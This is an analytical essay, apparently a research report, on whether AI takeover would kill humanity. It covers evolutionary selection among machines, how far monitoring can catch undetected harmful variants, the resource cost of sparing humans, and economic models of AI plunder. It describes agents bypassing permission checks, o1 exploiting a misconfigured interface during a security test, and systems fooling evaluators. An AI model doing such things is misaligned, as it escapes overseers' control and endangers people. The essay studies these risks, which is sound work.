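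### The 500-year estimate

Ellen reports Landry's estimate that selection among the parts of self-sufficient machinery would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in under 500 years. Carbon-based life took about 3.7 billion years to get from its origin to a species that began causing a mass extinction. Ellen lists four reasons why machines would be so much faster:

- Machine life would not start from scratch, since it could reuse software and infrastructure that already exist.
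- Standard hardware lets code spread quickly without much physical material having to move.
- Factories can reproduce hardware in days to months, whereas humans take decades to reproduce.
- The Earth's present state is much further from what machines need than from what organic life needs, so machines would have more to change.

The first three are good reasons to expect faster change than in biology. The fourth explains why the change would be large, but a larger change could just as well take longer. None of them gives a rate, and Ellen does not derive the 500-year figure from them.

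A simple calculation shows what such an estimate would require. Suppose that a harmful variant starts as one part in a million and that in each generation it multiplies faster than the alternatives by a fraction *s*. If nothing else interferes, then

generations until it makes up half the population = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1 + *s*)

With one generation a month, the variant reaches half the population within 500 years if *s* is at least about 0.23%. If a generation lasts two years, *s* has to be at least about 5.7%. With monthly generations and an *s* of 10%, it would take 12 years. Landry's figure is therefore not absurd, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to remove the variant, which is the point in dispute.

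### Accurate copying

Selection needs variation, but computers can copy information very accurately. If a system stores its code and designs in several places, it can compare the copies and repair any that differ. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of error. A majority vote among three copies is then wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among five about 0.001%. Anders Sandberg said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that combining several unreliable processes can produce a very reliable one if their error rates are below a certain threshold, and he thinks something similar might happen with AI.

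A commenter on Ellen's post took this idea much further, suggesting that an aligned AI could begin by designing a successor with such good error correction that practically none of its copies would become corrupted before the heat death of the universe.

Ellen accepts that error correction works well for individual bits, but a system that learns has to change its own code. A check that always restored the original would prevent learning as well as damage, so the system would need some way to tell good changes from bad ones. Telling them apart gets harder at higher levels. It is easy to check whether a stored bit has flipped, but there is no simple test for whether a neural network has learned something harmful, or whether ten thousand factories are interacting badly. Redundancy also fails when errors are not independent. If all five copies contain the same design flaw, they will agree on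 the same wrong answer and the vote will not catch it.

Yen's summary gives a mathematical reason for pessimism. By Rice's theorem, no program can determine for every possible program whether its behavior has some property, such as being safe. But some programs can still be checked, and a system could choose to run only those. Yen answers that such an AI would write its own code without restriction. However, an aligned system would have good reason to restrict itself, and engineers already restrict aircraft software in this way. It is unclear how much ability the system would lose by doing so, and whether rivals that accepted no such limit would overtake it.

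### When selection wins

The existence of selection pressure does not show which way a population will change. The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, separates the two questions. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses it to introduce a model of AI systems that design their own successors. For any trait *z*,

change in average *z* = Cov(relative fitness, *z*) + average(*z* of offspring − *z* of parent)

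The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The other term measures how the trait changes between parent and offspring, with more weight on parents that reproduce more.

Let *z* be the harm that a part does to the human environment. Ellen gives reasons to think that more harmful parts would often multiply faster, which would make the covariance positive. In biology, the change between parent and offspring comes mainly from small, random mutations, but a superintelligence could make that change large and negative by redesigning each generation of parts to do less harm. Average harm would then fall even though selection favored more harmful parts. So Ellen may well be right that this pressure would never disappear, but average harm would rise only if the pressure were stronger than the effect of the redesign.

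Harris's results also show that evolution among self-designing systems has no guaranteed direction. Without further assumptions, average fitness in the model can fall toward zero. Fitness does converge to the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing an exact copy of itself whose descendants will all be exact copies too. Accurate copying is not safe in itself, because it preserves whatever succeeds, good or bad. The model assumes that humans decide how much computing power each lineage gets, but a self-sufficient AI would no longer be under that control.

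### Variants that escape detection

Imperfect monitoring can overcome a selective advantage. If a variant has a selective advantage *s* and monitoring removes a fraction *c* of its carriers in each generation, the variant spreads only when (1 + *s*)(1 − *c*) is greater than 1. For a variant with a 1% advantage, removing 1% of its carriers per generation is enough to make it decline.

Ellen's best reply is that this works only for variants the system can recognize. For a variant that no check can detect, *c* is zero, so any advantage will let it spread. Error correction removes its competitors, leaving a population full of variants the checks miss. Better checks would select for variants even harder to find.

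Harris proves a version of this for deception. In Harris's model, a system's fitness is the sum of its real ability and its skill at fooling the people who evaluate it. If the two evolve independently, and the conditions for fitness to reach its maximum hold, evolution drives both to their maximum. Harris suggests rewarding objective performance on a computing task instead of human impressions. Systems might still find ways to cheat on the task, but they would gain nothing from fooling people.

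*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how a fault could spread among systems like today's. Two coding agents discover the same trick for getting around a permission check. One uses it but saves nothing. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and uses the trick again. If developers later train a model on that agent's work, the model may learn the trick too. Checking for security problems when the system decides which changes to keep could stop the trick from spreading, if the check detects it.

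Still, a variant that can't be detected from its code can have detectable effects. To kill people, it has to change the air, water, food supply or temperature, and instruments or sick people would reveal the change. A superintelligence that cared about humans could monitor these conditions directly, without understanding every part that affected them. Ellen considers temperature and pressure misleading examples because they are easy to measure, and expects the trouble to come from countless subtler conditions. She may be right, but people would soon notice a condition that was killing everyone. I worry more that the system might notice the harm too late, or be unable to trace the cause and remove it.

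How late a correction can come and still work depends on how errors grow. Petillo contrasts a gas, in which the random movements of molecules average out, with three bodies orbiting one another, where a tiny error in measurement grows until prediction fails. A world that behaved like the three bodies would be very hard to plan in advance. But control often works without long-range prediction. A ship's autopilot, for example, holds its course by correcting small deviations as they occur, without forecasting the waves. Petillo replies in *Lenses of Control* that engineers succeed at narrow tasks, such as preventing plane crashes, but have put much less effort into the far more complex task of managing what air travel does to society. A superintelligence whose actions affected the whole world would face the harder task, though it would presumably also put more effort into it than the aircraft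 industry has.

### Norms, barriers and other planets

AI systems might also show restraint for cultural reasons. Critics of the theory point to India, where the Hindu majority has protected cattle for centuries though it could have eaten them. Ellen answers that this is a short time in evolutionary terms, and that cattle need nearly the same environment as people. Among machines, restraint would have to be almost universal, because any group that abandoned it could keep growing.

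In Yen's summary, humans also need physical separation from machines. They could survive behind a barrier that kept machine industry out, but it would have to stay perfect forever, since a single pinhole would let machines in to multiply. In *The Robot, the Puppet Master, and the Psychohistorian*, Petillo notes the common assumption that an AI that disliked people would simply leave for space. Ellen expects some of the machinery to stay behind and its growth to eventually be fatal.

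All of these replies assume that a small breach grows unopposed. Britain has had several outbreaks of foot-and-mouth disease and has eradicated each of them, even though its border controls are imperfect. A superintelligence that wanted to protect the Earth could likewise destroy machinery that broke the rules, as long as it was stronger than the rule-breakers and noticed them in time. It could also move most of its industry to other planets and keep only a guard here. An aligned system that found Landry's reasoning convincing might refuse to build self-sufficient industry at all.

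These possibilities refute the claim that compatibility is impossible in principle, unless someone proves the fifth premise. They don't show that a real superintelligence would take these precautions. The precautions would also work much better for a single dominant system than for many rivals of similar strength, none of which could easily police the others.

### Natural selection without incompatible chemistry

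*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) bases a separate evolutionary argument on this kind of rivalry. It argues that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, in the sense that they spread copies of their own information at the expense of others. They can do this without intending to, just as a cuckoo can lay its eggs in other birds' nests without understanding why.

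Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems could easily meet all three. Companies adapt them to different tasks, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers copy or buy whatever works best.

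The selection comes mostly from competition between companies and between armed forces. If one company tells its AI agents never to break the law and a less responsible one tells its agents not to get caught, the second company's agents have more options and will tend to do better. Other companies will then feel pressure to do the same. Competition also pushes companies to give agents more freedom and to drop human checks that slow them down. Hendrycks adds that many generations of AI could pass in minutes, so selection would have time to act even if the transition were short.

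Hendrycks's argument works even if machines and people thrive in identical conditions. Its main prediction is that humans will lose control of their future, whereas Landry and Ellen predict a planet that nobody can live on. His argument also requires competition among many systems, while Landry and Ellen apply their theory to a single AI system by treating its parts as the population. Hendrycks does not expect one developer to dominate the field, but he accepts that unprecedented global coordination could stop the process.

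Hendrycks's argument is weakest where it assumes that selfish systems will be fitter. As long as people decide which systems to buy and run, being useful to people is an advantage, and Hendrycks lists it as a trait that selection could favor. He also lists merely appearing useful, and Harris's result on deception applies to that trait. Laws and inspections can put harmful systems at a disadvantage. Hendrycks proposes such measures, along with work on the systems' motives. His argument gives a reason to expect trouble under present competition, but he does not claim that the trouble is unavoidable.

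### What would settle the dispute

Both evolutionary arguments depend on quantities that researchers could measure, at least in principle. One is copying fidelity, meaning how often a change in behavior survives all of a system's checks and passes to the next generation. The error rate for stored bits is a poor measure of this, because a perfectly copied program can still learn something harmful.

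Selection also depends on how much variation affects future production. Most changes to a part will have no effect on how many similar parts the system goes on to make. A chip does not reproduce, since a factory makes its replacement from a stored design. If that design comes from a central archive that the old chip cannot influence, selection has almost no variation in the chip's side effects to act on. It has much more if local factories adjust their own designs and keep whatever raises output.

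Whether harmful variants spread depends on how the strength of selection, which is their advantage *s* over harmless variants, compares with the fraction *c* of them that monitoring removes. A harmful variant with no advantage would not reliably spread even without monitoring. Reasonable estimates of *s*, *c* and the length of a generation could replace Landry's 500 years with a calculation.

Nobody can measure these things in self-sufficient machinery because none exists, but researchers could start with groups of AI agents that save skills and pass them on. They could plant harmful shortcuts in some agents, let the group work through many rounds of tasks, and count how many shortcuts spread with and without checks. This would only test for problems the researchers had already thought of, so the results would probably make monitoring look better than it is.

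## What it would cost to leave humans alive

The third step of the argument is that a superintelligence would have to give up too much to make room for humans. Suppose misaligned AI systems have taken over and nobody can force them to do anything. People then survive only if the systems have their own reason to spare them, and the more the systems must give up to do so, the stronger that reason must be. How much they would have to give up is easier to estimate than the motives of a machine that nobody has built.

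### Earth's share of the sunlight

A superintelligence that wanted as much energy as possible could surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. Earth would freeze unless the AI left a gap for its sunlight. At Earth's distance *d*, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, catches as much of it as a flat disc of area π*R*² would, so

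share = π*R*² / (4π*d*²) = (*R* / 2*d*)²

Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths (4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰) of the Sun's light, given its radius of about 6.4 million meters and its distance from the Sun of about 150 billion meters. In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. If energy were the only limit on a century-long construction project, giving up this share of sunlight would delay completion by about a second and a half.

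The figure is a minimum because the Sun is a disc rather than a point, so a gap in collectors close to it would also let out light that misses Earth. But even a gap that let out 100,000 times as much light as Earth receives would lose less than 0.005% of the Sun's output.

Keeping people alive without the rest of nature would take far less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly two parts in a quadrillion of what the Sun produces. Growing their food would take much more, because crops store only a small part of the light that falls on them, but still only a small fraction of the sunlight Earth receives.

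### The price of a delay

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that sparing people would mainly delay the AI systems. After a takeover, the systems might very rapidly expand machine-run mining, energy and manufacturing. Left unchecked, this expansion could boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials. To keep people alive, the systems would have to pause or slow the expansion while they built shelters and moved people into them. Greenblatt guesses that the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year, and that the systems would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

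The philosopher Toby Ord supplies the figures needed to check this. As Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains, space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies are constantly passing beyond the reach of anything that sets out from here, even light. About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, inside a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light-years. That radius shrinks by about one light-year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is

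3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is about one part in five billion, or three galaxies. A month's delay loses about one part in 66 billion, and the loss reaches a billionth only after about five and a half years. Greenblatt's figure therefore holds for delays of the length he expects. That length is a guess, but even a badly wrong guess wouldn't change the conclusion, because a million-year delay would lose only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies.

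The proportions are nearly the same for spacecraft traveling at 2% to 100% of the speed of light, but they depend on the standard assumption that dark energy, which accelerates the universe's expansion, stays constant. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies a civilization could reach, and a delay would matter less. If dark energy grew stronger, it could eventually tear galaxies apart, and a superintelligence would have more reason to hurry.

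Stars would also keep burning during the delay, but they turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light. Ord notes that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, so a civilization that could use such energy sources would lose little by missing the starlight.

The calculations for sunlight and delay use different totals. The first treats Earth's sunlight as a share of the energy an AI could collect while the Sun was its main source, whereas the second measures how much delay would reduce all the resources it could ever own. The Sun is one of at least 10²¹ reachable stars, so in the long run an AI would lose far less by leaving people the whole Sun than by waiting a month.

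### Three ways to spare people

Greenblatt ranks three options by price. The last column converts each price into time using Ord's rate of loss.

| What the AI preserves | Price, as a share of all reachable resources | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, with its oceans and wildlife | Probably under one billionth | Under five and a half years |
| Human bodies, in shelters | Less than preserving Earth | Probably under a month |
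| Uploaded minds only | About one trillionth, perhaps less | About two days |

An upload is a digital copy of a person's brain that runs as software. Greenblatt counts uploading someone without consent as death, unless the person would accept it on reflection. Many people would count it as death even then. A system with only a slight concern for humans might upload them to save resources, which many of them would regard as being killed.

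Survivors could also be dangerous to the AI. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that a rogue AI might find it easier to take them apart than to protect itself against whatever they made next. This risk could matter far more to the AI than the resources. If leaving people free gave them a one-in-a-million chance of ruining its plans, the expected loss would be as large as the loss from a delay of more than 5,000 years. The AI could reduce the risk by guarding people and keeping them away from advanced computers, which would probably take few resources but would leave people much less free.

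Soares adds that an AI indifferent to people could use both the Sun and life on Earth for energy, and would burn the biosphere as long as this yielded more energy than it took. By his rough recollection, burning a square meter of the biosphere releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Even if that held across Earth's whole surface, the total would be less than the Sun emits in a thousandth of a second. The gain is tiny, but the AI would have no reason to turn it down.

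### Why slight concern might be enough

If sparing people takes less than a billionth of a superintelligence's resources, a system that cared enough to devote a billionth to them would keep them alive. Human behavior suggests that such slight concern need not be rare. A billionth of the world's annual output is a little over $100,000, and people spend far more than that on protecting wild animals. They also kill billions of animals a year for food, so slight concern offers little protection when killing is useful. But in Greenblatt's account of industrial expansion, human deaths are mostly a side effect that a system could avoid with few resources.

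Even if training fails to produce an aligned AI, it might leave the AI with some concern for humans, since models learn from human writing and developers reward them for being helpful. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least slight motivation to keep humans alive, from training or from outside incentives. He gives about a 20% chance that slight motivation would not be enough, so the chance that it exists and is enough is around 70%. He still thinks extinction is about 25% likely after a takeover, partly because AI systems might kill people to gain or keep power.

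In his essay, Yudkowsky responds to a simpler argument, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but there is no reason to expect him to unless he wants to. Even if he gave $77 each to randomly chosen purposes, his money would run out after about two billion gifts, far fewer than the number of possible purposes.

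This defeats the argument from size but is weaker against Greenblatt's, because a system trained on human writing would be more likely to care about humans than about a purpose chosen at random. The essay accepts that an AI with some fondness for life on Earth could leave a gap for sunlight. The two writers therefore have no real dispute about how much the AI would give up by doing so, but they disagree about whether it is likely to have that fondness.

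### When a slight preference never wins

A system can have a real preference for keeping people alive and still kill them if it cares more about a conflicting goal. A driver who slightly prefers the scenic road but cares more about arriving early might take the highway every day.

A reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes describes an AI that loses one unit of value for each living human it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it can use. It would lose as much value by killing eight billion people as by giving up eight million stars. The commenter concludes that this AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive, but that holds only if the delay is short. On Ord's figures, thousands of stars pass out of reach every second, so the AI would accept a delay of a few hours at most, and would let people die if saving them took a month.

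The outcome depends on how the AI values additional resources. Let *N* be the number of galaxies it can reach, *c* the share it loses by sparing people, and *B* the value it places on their survival. If every galaxy is worth the same amount *a*, it spares them only when

*B* > *a* × *c* × *N*

For a year's delay, this means that humanity must be worth more to the AI than about three galaxies. But if the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so that each further galaxy matters less, the condition is

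*B* > ln(*N*) − ln(*N*(1 − *c*)) ≈ *c*

The calculation no longer depends on the number of galaxies. The AI would accept a year's delay if it cared about human survival at least a quarter of a billionth as much as about doubling its resources. A rule against killing could also protect people without the AI weighing their lives against galaxies, just as most people would not murder a neighbor to get a slightly bigger garden.

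Yudkowsky expects a system closer to the first kind, for three reasons. If training gives an AI a hundred different goals, there will probably be at least one that it can always serve a little better by using more energy. A lazier system might build a successor that was not lazy. Companies would also replace an AI that did too little with a more profitable one.

He illustrates the effects of such training with a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model searched the network, found a badly configured control interface, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the secret text o1 had been asked to find. This is good evidence that training on hard problems makes systems persistent, but finishing an assigned task by an unexpected route is very different from wanting every star. An AI could pursue each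 task persistently and stop when it was done.

### Whether the concern would be the right kind

Soares thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car was invented. Horses are still around largely because some people enjoy having them. To keep humans for the same reason, a superintelligence would have to enjoy having them around more than anything else it could make from the same matter.

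Yudkowsky and Soares develop this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their book's supplement, which ends, "Caring doesn't come free." They doubt that AI systems will pick up preferences from everything in their training data, because doing so seems to them a human quirk. If a system did acquire a slight preference for people getting what they want, its other preferences would probably distort that one. People who value nature might still alter or remove mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that valued humans might likewise want to alter humans.

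The preference can also be interpreted in many ways. The AI could grant every wish that fits within an energy budget, including someone's wish for humanity's destruction. It could hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or give all animals nearly equal weight and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous.

Some of these outcomes would kill everyone, but in others people survive in a world they do not control. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that people would keep their influence than to doubt that they would survive. It also assumes that the AI acts on its own idea of what is good for people. An AI that cared about what existing people wanted could ask them, or leave them alone when it was unsure. Doing that well may be easier than building an ideal society.

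The commenter on Greenblatt's notes has a different reason for doubt, which is that a takeover would be evidence that alignment had gone badly. Developers who could instill real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover, so the systems that do take over are the ones least likely to have it. A failed attempt to instill concern would be more likely to produce an AI that runs crude simulations of people praising its work. Neither the commenter's odds nor Greenblatt's come from data. The commenter puts the chance of useful concern from training at about 1%, and the chance from all sources together at no more than 10–15%, compared with Greenblatt's 85%.

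### Trade with distant agents

An AI that did not care about humans might still spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. It might meet aliens who cared about humans or would buy them from it. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, in which two parties who never communicate each do something the other wants because each can predict what the other will do.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) gives a concrete version. Suppose that humanity, or a species like it, builds an aligned superintelligence and settles much of the reachable universe. This civilization then runs many simulations of societies about to build their own superintelligence, realistic enough to fool a young AI. If an AI takes over in a simulation but spares the people, the simulators give it ten real planets. To qualify, it must alter its own code so that it will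 never harm them, and must do this before it can find out whether its world is real. An AI that harms people, or puts off the change to investigate, gets at most a computer server to run on.

An AI that takes over in the real world cannot rule out that it is in one of these simulations. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that it is. In Matolcsi's example, sparing people gains it ten planets if its world is simulated and costs it one planet if its world is real, so it should spare them whenever

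10 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

This is true for any *p* above one in eleven. But the AI would give up more than one planet if sparing people also delayed its expansion. A month's delay would lose it about a quarter of a galaxy, which ten planets would not make up for. A civilization with billions of galaxies could offer a whole one instead, and an AI facing a month's delay should accept if *p* was above 20%.

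Matolcsi reports and answers several objections from Soares. One is that humanity may already be almost certain to fail. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. If success would take 75 lucky events, each with even odds, the successful branches have a combined weight of 1 in 2⁷⁵, or about 1 in 4 × 10²². Soares estimates that the survivors, using everything they owned, would struggle to buy even one star for the humans in the failed branches. Ord's range of 10²¹ to 10²³ reachable stars gives roughly the same answer, between a small fraction of a star and about three. Matolcsi does not believe the odds are nearly so bad, and sees no reason to count branches from today rather than from 200 years ago.

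Soares also doubts that successful humans could guess what a lost AI had wanted, or would choose to spend their resources this way. Simulators could avoid the first problem by offering the AI planets to use as it liked. A few willing people might be enough to overcome the second, and Matolcsi has promised to contribute if the chance comes.

These answers are reasonable, but the trade depends on several conditions. Some civilization must succeed and care about strangers, and the AI must take the possibility of simulation seriously and commit itself before it can check. The commenter gives 1% to trade with humans in other branches and only 5–10% to trade with aliens, because the aliens would have to mind the loss of humans so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for it. Greenblatt thinks it very likely that some powerful beings care about things like human survival,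 but accepts that the AI might not respond to any of these incentives. I would not rely on such trade to save anyone, but it is another reason to doubt that death is certain.

### When a low price goes unpaid

Even a system with the right kind of concern might fail to act on it, and Greenblatt describes three ways this could happen.

The AI might be impatient. If it valued each year 5% less than the one before, waiting a month would lose it about 0.4% of the future's value, nearly 300 million times the loss from galaxies becoming unreachable in that month. Greenblatt replies that an impatient AI would also be less eager to take over, because a takeover takes time, and more willing to accept a deal from humans.

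Protecting people would take a larger sacrifice if several AI systems were racing to expand and could not agree on a truce. Suppose two of them have equal amounts of industry, which doubles every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its share of all industry falls from half to a third, whereas a lone system would lose about one part in 66 billion from the same pause. If its rivals kept heating the planet, a system that cared about people would also have to stop them or reach an agreement with them. Over many generations, competition might then remove the systems that made such sacrifices, as Hendrycks argues on evolutionary grounds.

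Finally, the AI might mildly want humans to survive but never act on it. People and organizations often neglect things they would mildly like to do, even those that take few resources, because each one requires attention and planning. Greenblatt thinks it plausible but unlikely that a superintelligence would neglect human survival in this way. It would have far more attention to spare than any human organization, but it might also have far more minor aims.

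### Whose wealth is the measure

Leaving humans all the sunlight that reaches Earth, or even a quarter of a galaxy, would take a tiny share of the resources of a superintelligence able to collect the Sun's whole output and settle billions of galaxies. Both are vast by human standards. The sunlight alone supplies more than 10,000 times the 12 trillion watts that Ord says humanity now controls. It is therefore doubtful that such a system would lose much by letting humans survive, unless it was impatient, caught in a race or afraid of what the survivors might do. Without one of those conditions, the third step has to rely on the system having almost no concern for people, because the resources needed to spare them would give it very little reason not to.

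An AI would have to give up more for compatibility than for human survival alone, because compatibility also requires people to keep real influence over their future. If that meant control of even 1% of the reachable galaxies, the AI would have to give up about 200 million galaxies, more than 50 million times what it would lose from a year's delay. An AI with very slight concern for people might preserve Earth and keep everything else for itself.

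## Whether trade or threats could protect humans

A superintelligence with no concern for people would have no reason to give up even the tiny share of its resources needed to keep them alive, unless it got something in return. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson asks whether ordinary incentives could be enough to protect humans. The AI in his models gives human welfare no weight. It wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and across four cases humans have progressively less power to influence that choice.

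### Punishment and escape

In the first case, governments can still punish the AI with fines, limits on its electricity and computing power, or the loss of its internet access. Punishment would hurt the AI more than paying for the zinc, so it will trade if it expects governments to punish theft. But punishing it also hurts humans. Suppose a theft would do them 10 units of harm. If punishing the AI would do them 6 units of harm, they will punish it, so the AI buys its zinc. If punishing it would do them 15, they will put up with the theft, and the AI can work this out in advance. A society that relied on one AI system for its food and electricity might put up with theft, because switching the system off could do more damage.

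In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but other equally strong systems control neighboring territories. If the local AI takes everything, humans can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The local AI may therefore prefer to take only part of the zinc each year. This protection disappears if the systems collude, if people cannot cross the borders, or if no rival wants them to come.

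### A ruler that taxes

Humans have nowhere to go in the third case, because one AI dominates everything. Thompson applies the economist Mancur Olson's theory of autocracy, in which a secure ruler has a stake in what its subjects will produce later. The AI can plunder humans, which leaves them little reason or ability to produce more, or it can tax them and leave enough for production to continue. Let

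- *S* be its gain in the first period if it takes everything,
- *T* be its gain in each period if it taxes, and
- *s* be its gain in each later period if it has plundered.

The AI's patience is δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a unit of gain in the next period is worth to it now. Taxing forever is worth *T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T* / (1 − δ). Plunder is worth *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

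*T* / (1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10. The AI then taxes if 90δ is at least 60, that is, if δ is at least about 0.67. At a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and plundering 190. At 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and plundering 110. The same condition covers the case with rivals if *s* stands for what the AI can still take after people have fled.

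Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He warns that developers who try to make AI safer by giving it short-term preferences could make a powerful system more likely to plunder. Short-term goals might therefore make a takeover less likely but more harmful if it happened.

An AI that expects to exist for a long time can still have a low δ. If its industry doubles every year and it can invest stolen goods there, one unit today becomes two next year, so the AI will value a unit next year at half a unit today. In the example, a δ of 0.5 leads to plunder. The argument that the AI would tax rather than plunder is therefore weakest during a rapid industrial expansion, when the AI has the most profitable uses for whatever it takes.

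Even a patient AI ruler might not treat people well. Thompson regards slavery as a version of this case, where the owner provides food, healthcare and education as long as they raise output. The AI might also commit to a fixed tax schedule so that people would invest more. Humans would survive under either arrangement but have no real influence over their future.

### Payment in advance

In the last case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, so it has no stake in later production. It would steal any surplus, and humans therefore produce only what they need to live. This leaves the AI three choices: steal the little they have, ignore them, or pay now for zinc that they will produce later. Let *E* be the value of the zinc it could buy, *I* the value of ignoring humans and spending its effort elsewhere, and β its discount for the wait. It pays in advance if

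β*E* ≥ *I*

With *E* at 50 and *I* at 30, β has to be at least 0.6. The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. Bandits cannot steal goods that nobody has made yet, so people can make trade the better option for bandits by holding back production.

The model's weak point is that it leaves out the AI's option to threaten people who refuse to work. It also assumes that an AI that ignores humans will leave them the land they live on.

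In Thompson's models, the worst outcome therefore requires an impatient AI as well as humans who can neither punish it nor escape it.

### If machines could use the land better

This conclusion depends on human output being worth more to the AI than any other use of the same land and energy, a premise not tested in the models. To test it, suppose the AI can also remove the humans and use machines in their place, earning *R* per period. This extension of Thompson's paper is original to this report.

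If machines start earning *R* immediately, removal is worth *R* / (1 − δ), compared with *T* / (1 − δ) for taxing. With *R* at 60 and *T* at 40, removal is better at every level of patience, because both values are divided by the same 1 − δ.

The AI could gain even more by seizing what humans already had before replacing them. It would gain *S* once and then *R* in every later period, so the condition for taxing becomes δ(*S* − *R*) ≥ *S* − *T*. With *S* at 100 and *T* at 40, the required patience rises quickly as machines improve.

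| Machine earnings per period (*R*) | Lowest δ at which taxing pays |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | None |

Removing people and building the machines would also have a one-off cost, *K*. If machines earn *R* from the start, removal still beats taxing when

*K* < (*R* − *T*) / (1 − δ)

With *R* at 60 and *T* at 40, an AI with a δ of 0.67 would pay up to about 60 to replace humans. At 0.95 it would pay up to 400, and at 0.99 up to 2,000. A more patient AI is less inclined to plunder humans, but once machines can earn more than human taxes, it is also willing to pay more to replace humans.

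The numbers are only illustrations. The conclusion depends on whether *R* would exceed *T*, and taxes start at a disadvantage because they can come only from what people produce beyond their own needs.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them through side effects such as pollution. He suggests that humans might bribe it to stop, since greater harm gives them more reason to find a way to pay. But having more reason to pay does not give them anything the AI wants.

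### Comparative advantage and the price of food

In a footnote, Thompson defends the premise with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates it with a lawyer who bills clients $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in billings, so she saves $200 by hiring the accountant.

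A superintelligence might hire humans for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its own servers better than any human, but controlling repair robots would take computing power it could otherwise use to find primes. It might therefore pay people to do the repairs, perhaps with the formula for a vaccine.

This works only if the AI is short of something that humans do not use. An AI short of advanced chips could gain by employing people, who can live without them. But people need energy to live, and an AI short of energy would do the repairs itself because it could do them with less. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." They add that a very capable AI might solve an energy shortage by building fusion reactors,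 and then be short of chips again. But an AI that keeps building chips will also keep needing more energy to run them.

The principle also guarantees less than people often suppose. It implies that two parties can do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone, but *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that one of them could do better still by killing the other and taking its property. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* notes that the principle also doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains, so humans could gain from every trade and still earn too little to feed themselves.

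The research group Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how this could happen. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the value of the extra output that one more worker would add. Suppose total output is

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

where *A* is technology, *L* is labor, *K* is now machinery and buildings, *W* is land, and the exponents add up to 1. AI that can do every human job counts as labor. If labor and machinery both grow *n*-fold while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by *n*⁻ᶜ. For example, if *c* is 0.1, a thousandfold expansion cuts wages in half unless better technology makes up the difference.

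Technology might keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy push wages down. In an economy of humans, wages cannot stay below what workers need to live, because workers would die and the survivors' labor would become more valuable. If AI can replace workers, the lower limit is the cost of running a machine, which could be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

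Epoch AI's essay guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within a century. It does not predict starvation, since people could live on dividends, government payments or charity. But dividends and government payments depend on someone enforcing property rights and collecting taxes, so they offer little protection against an AI that nobody can force to do anything.

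### What happened to horses

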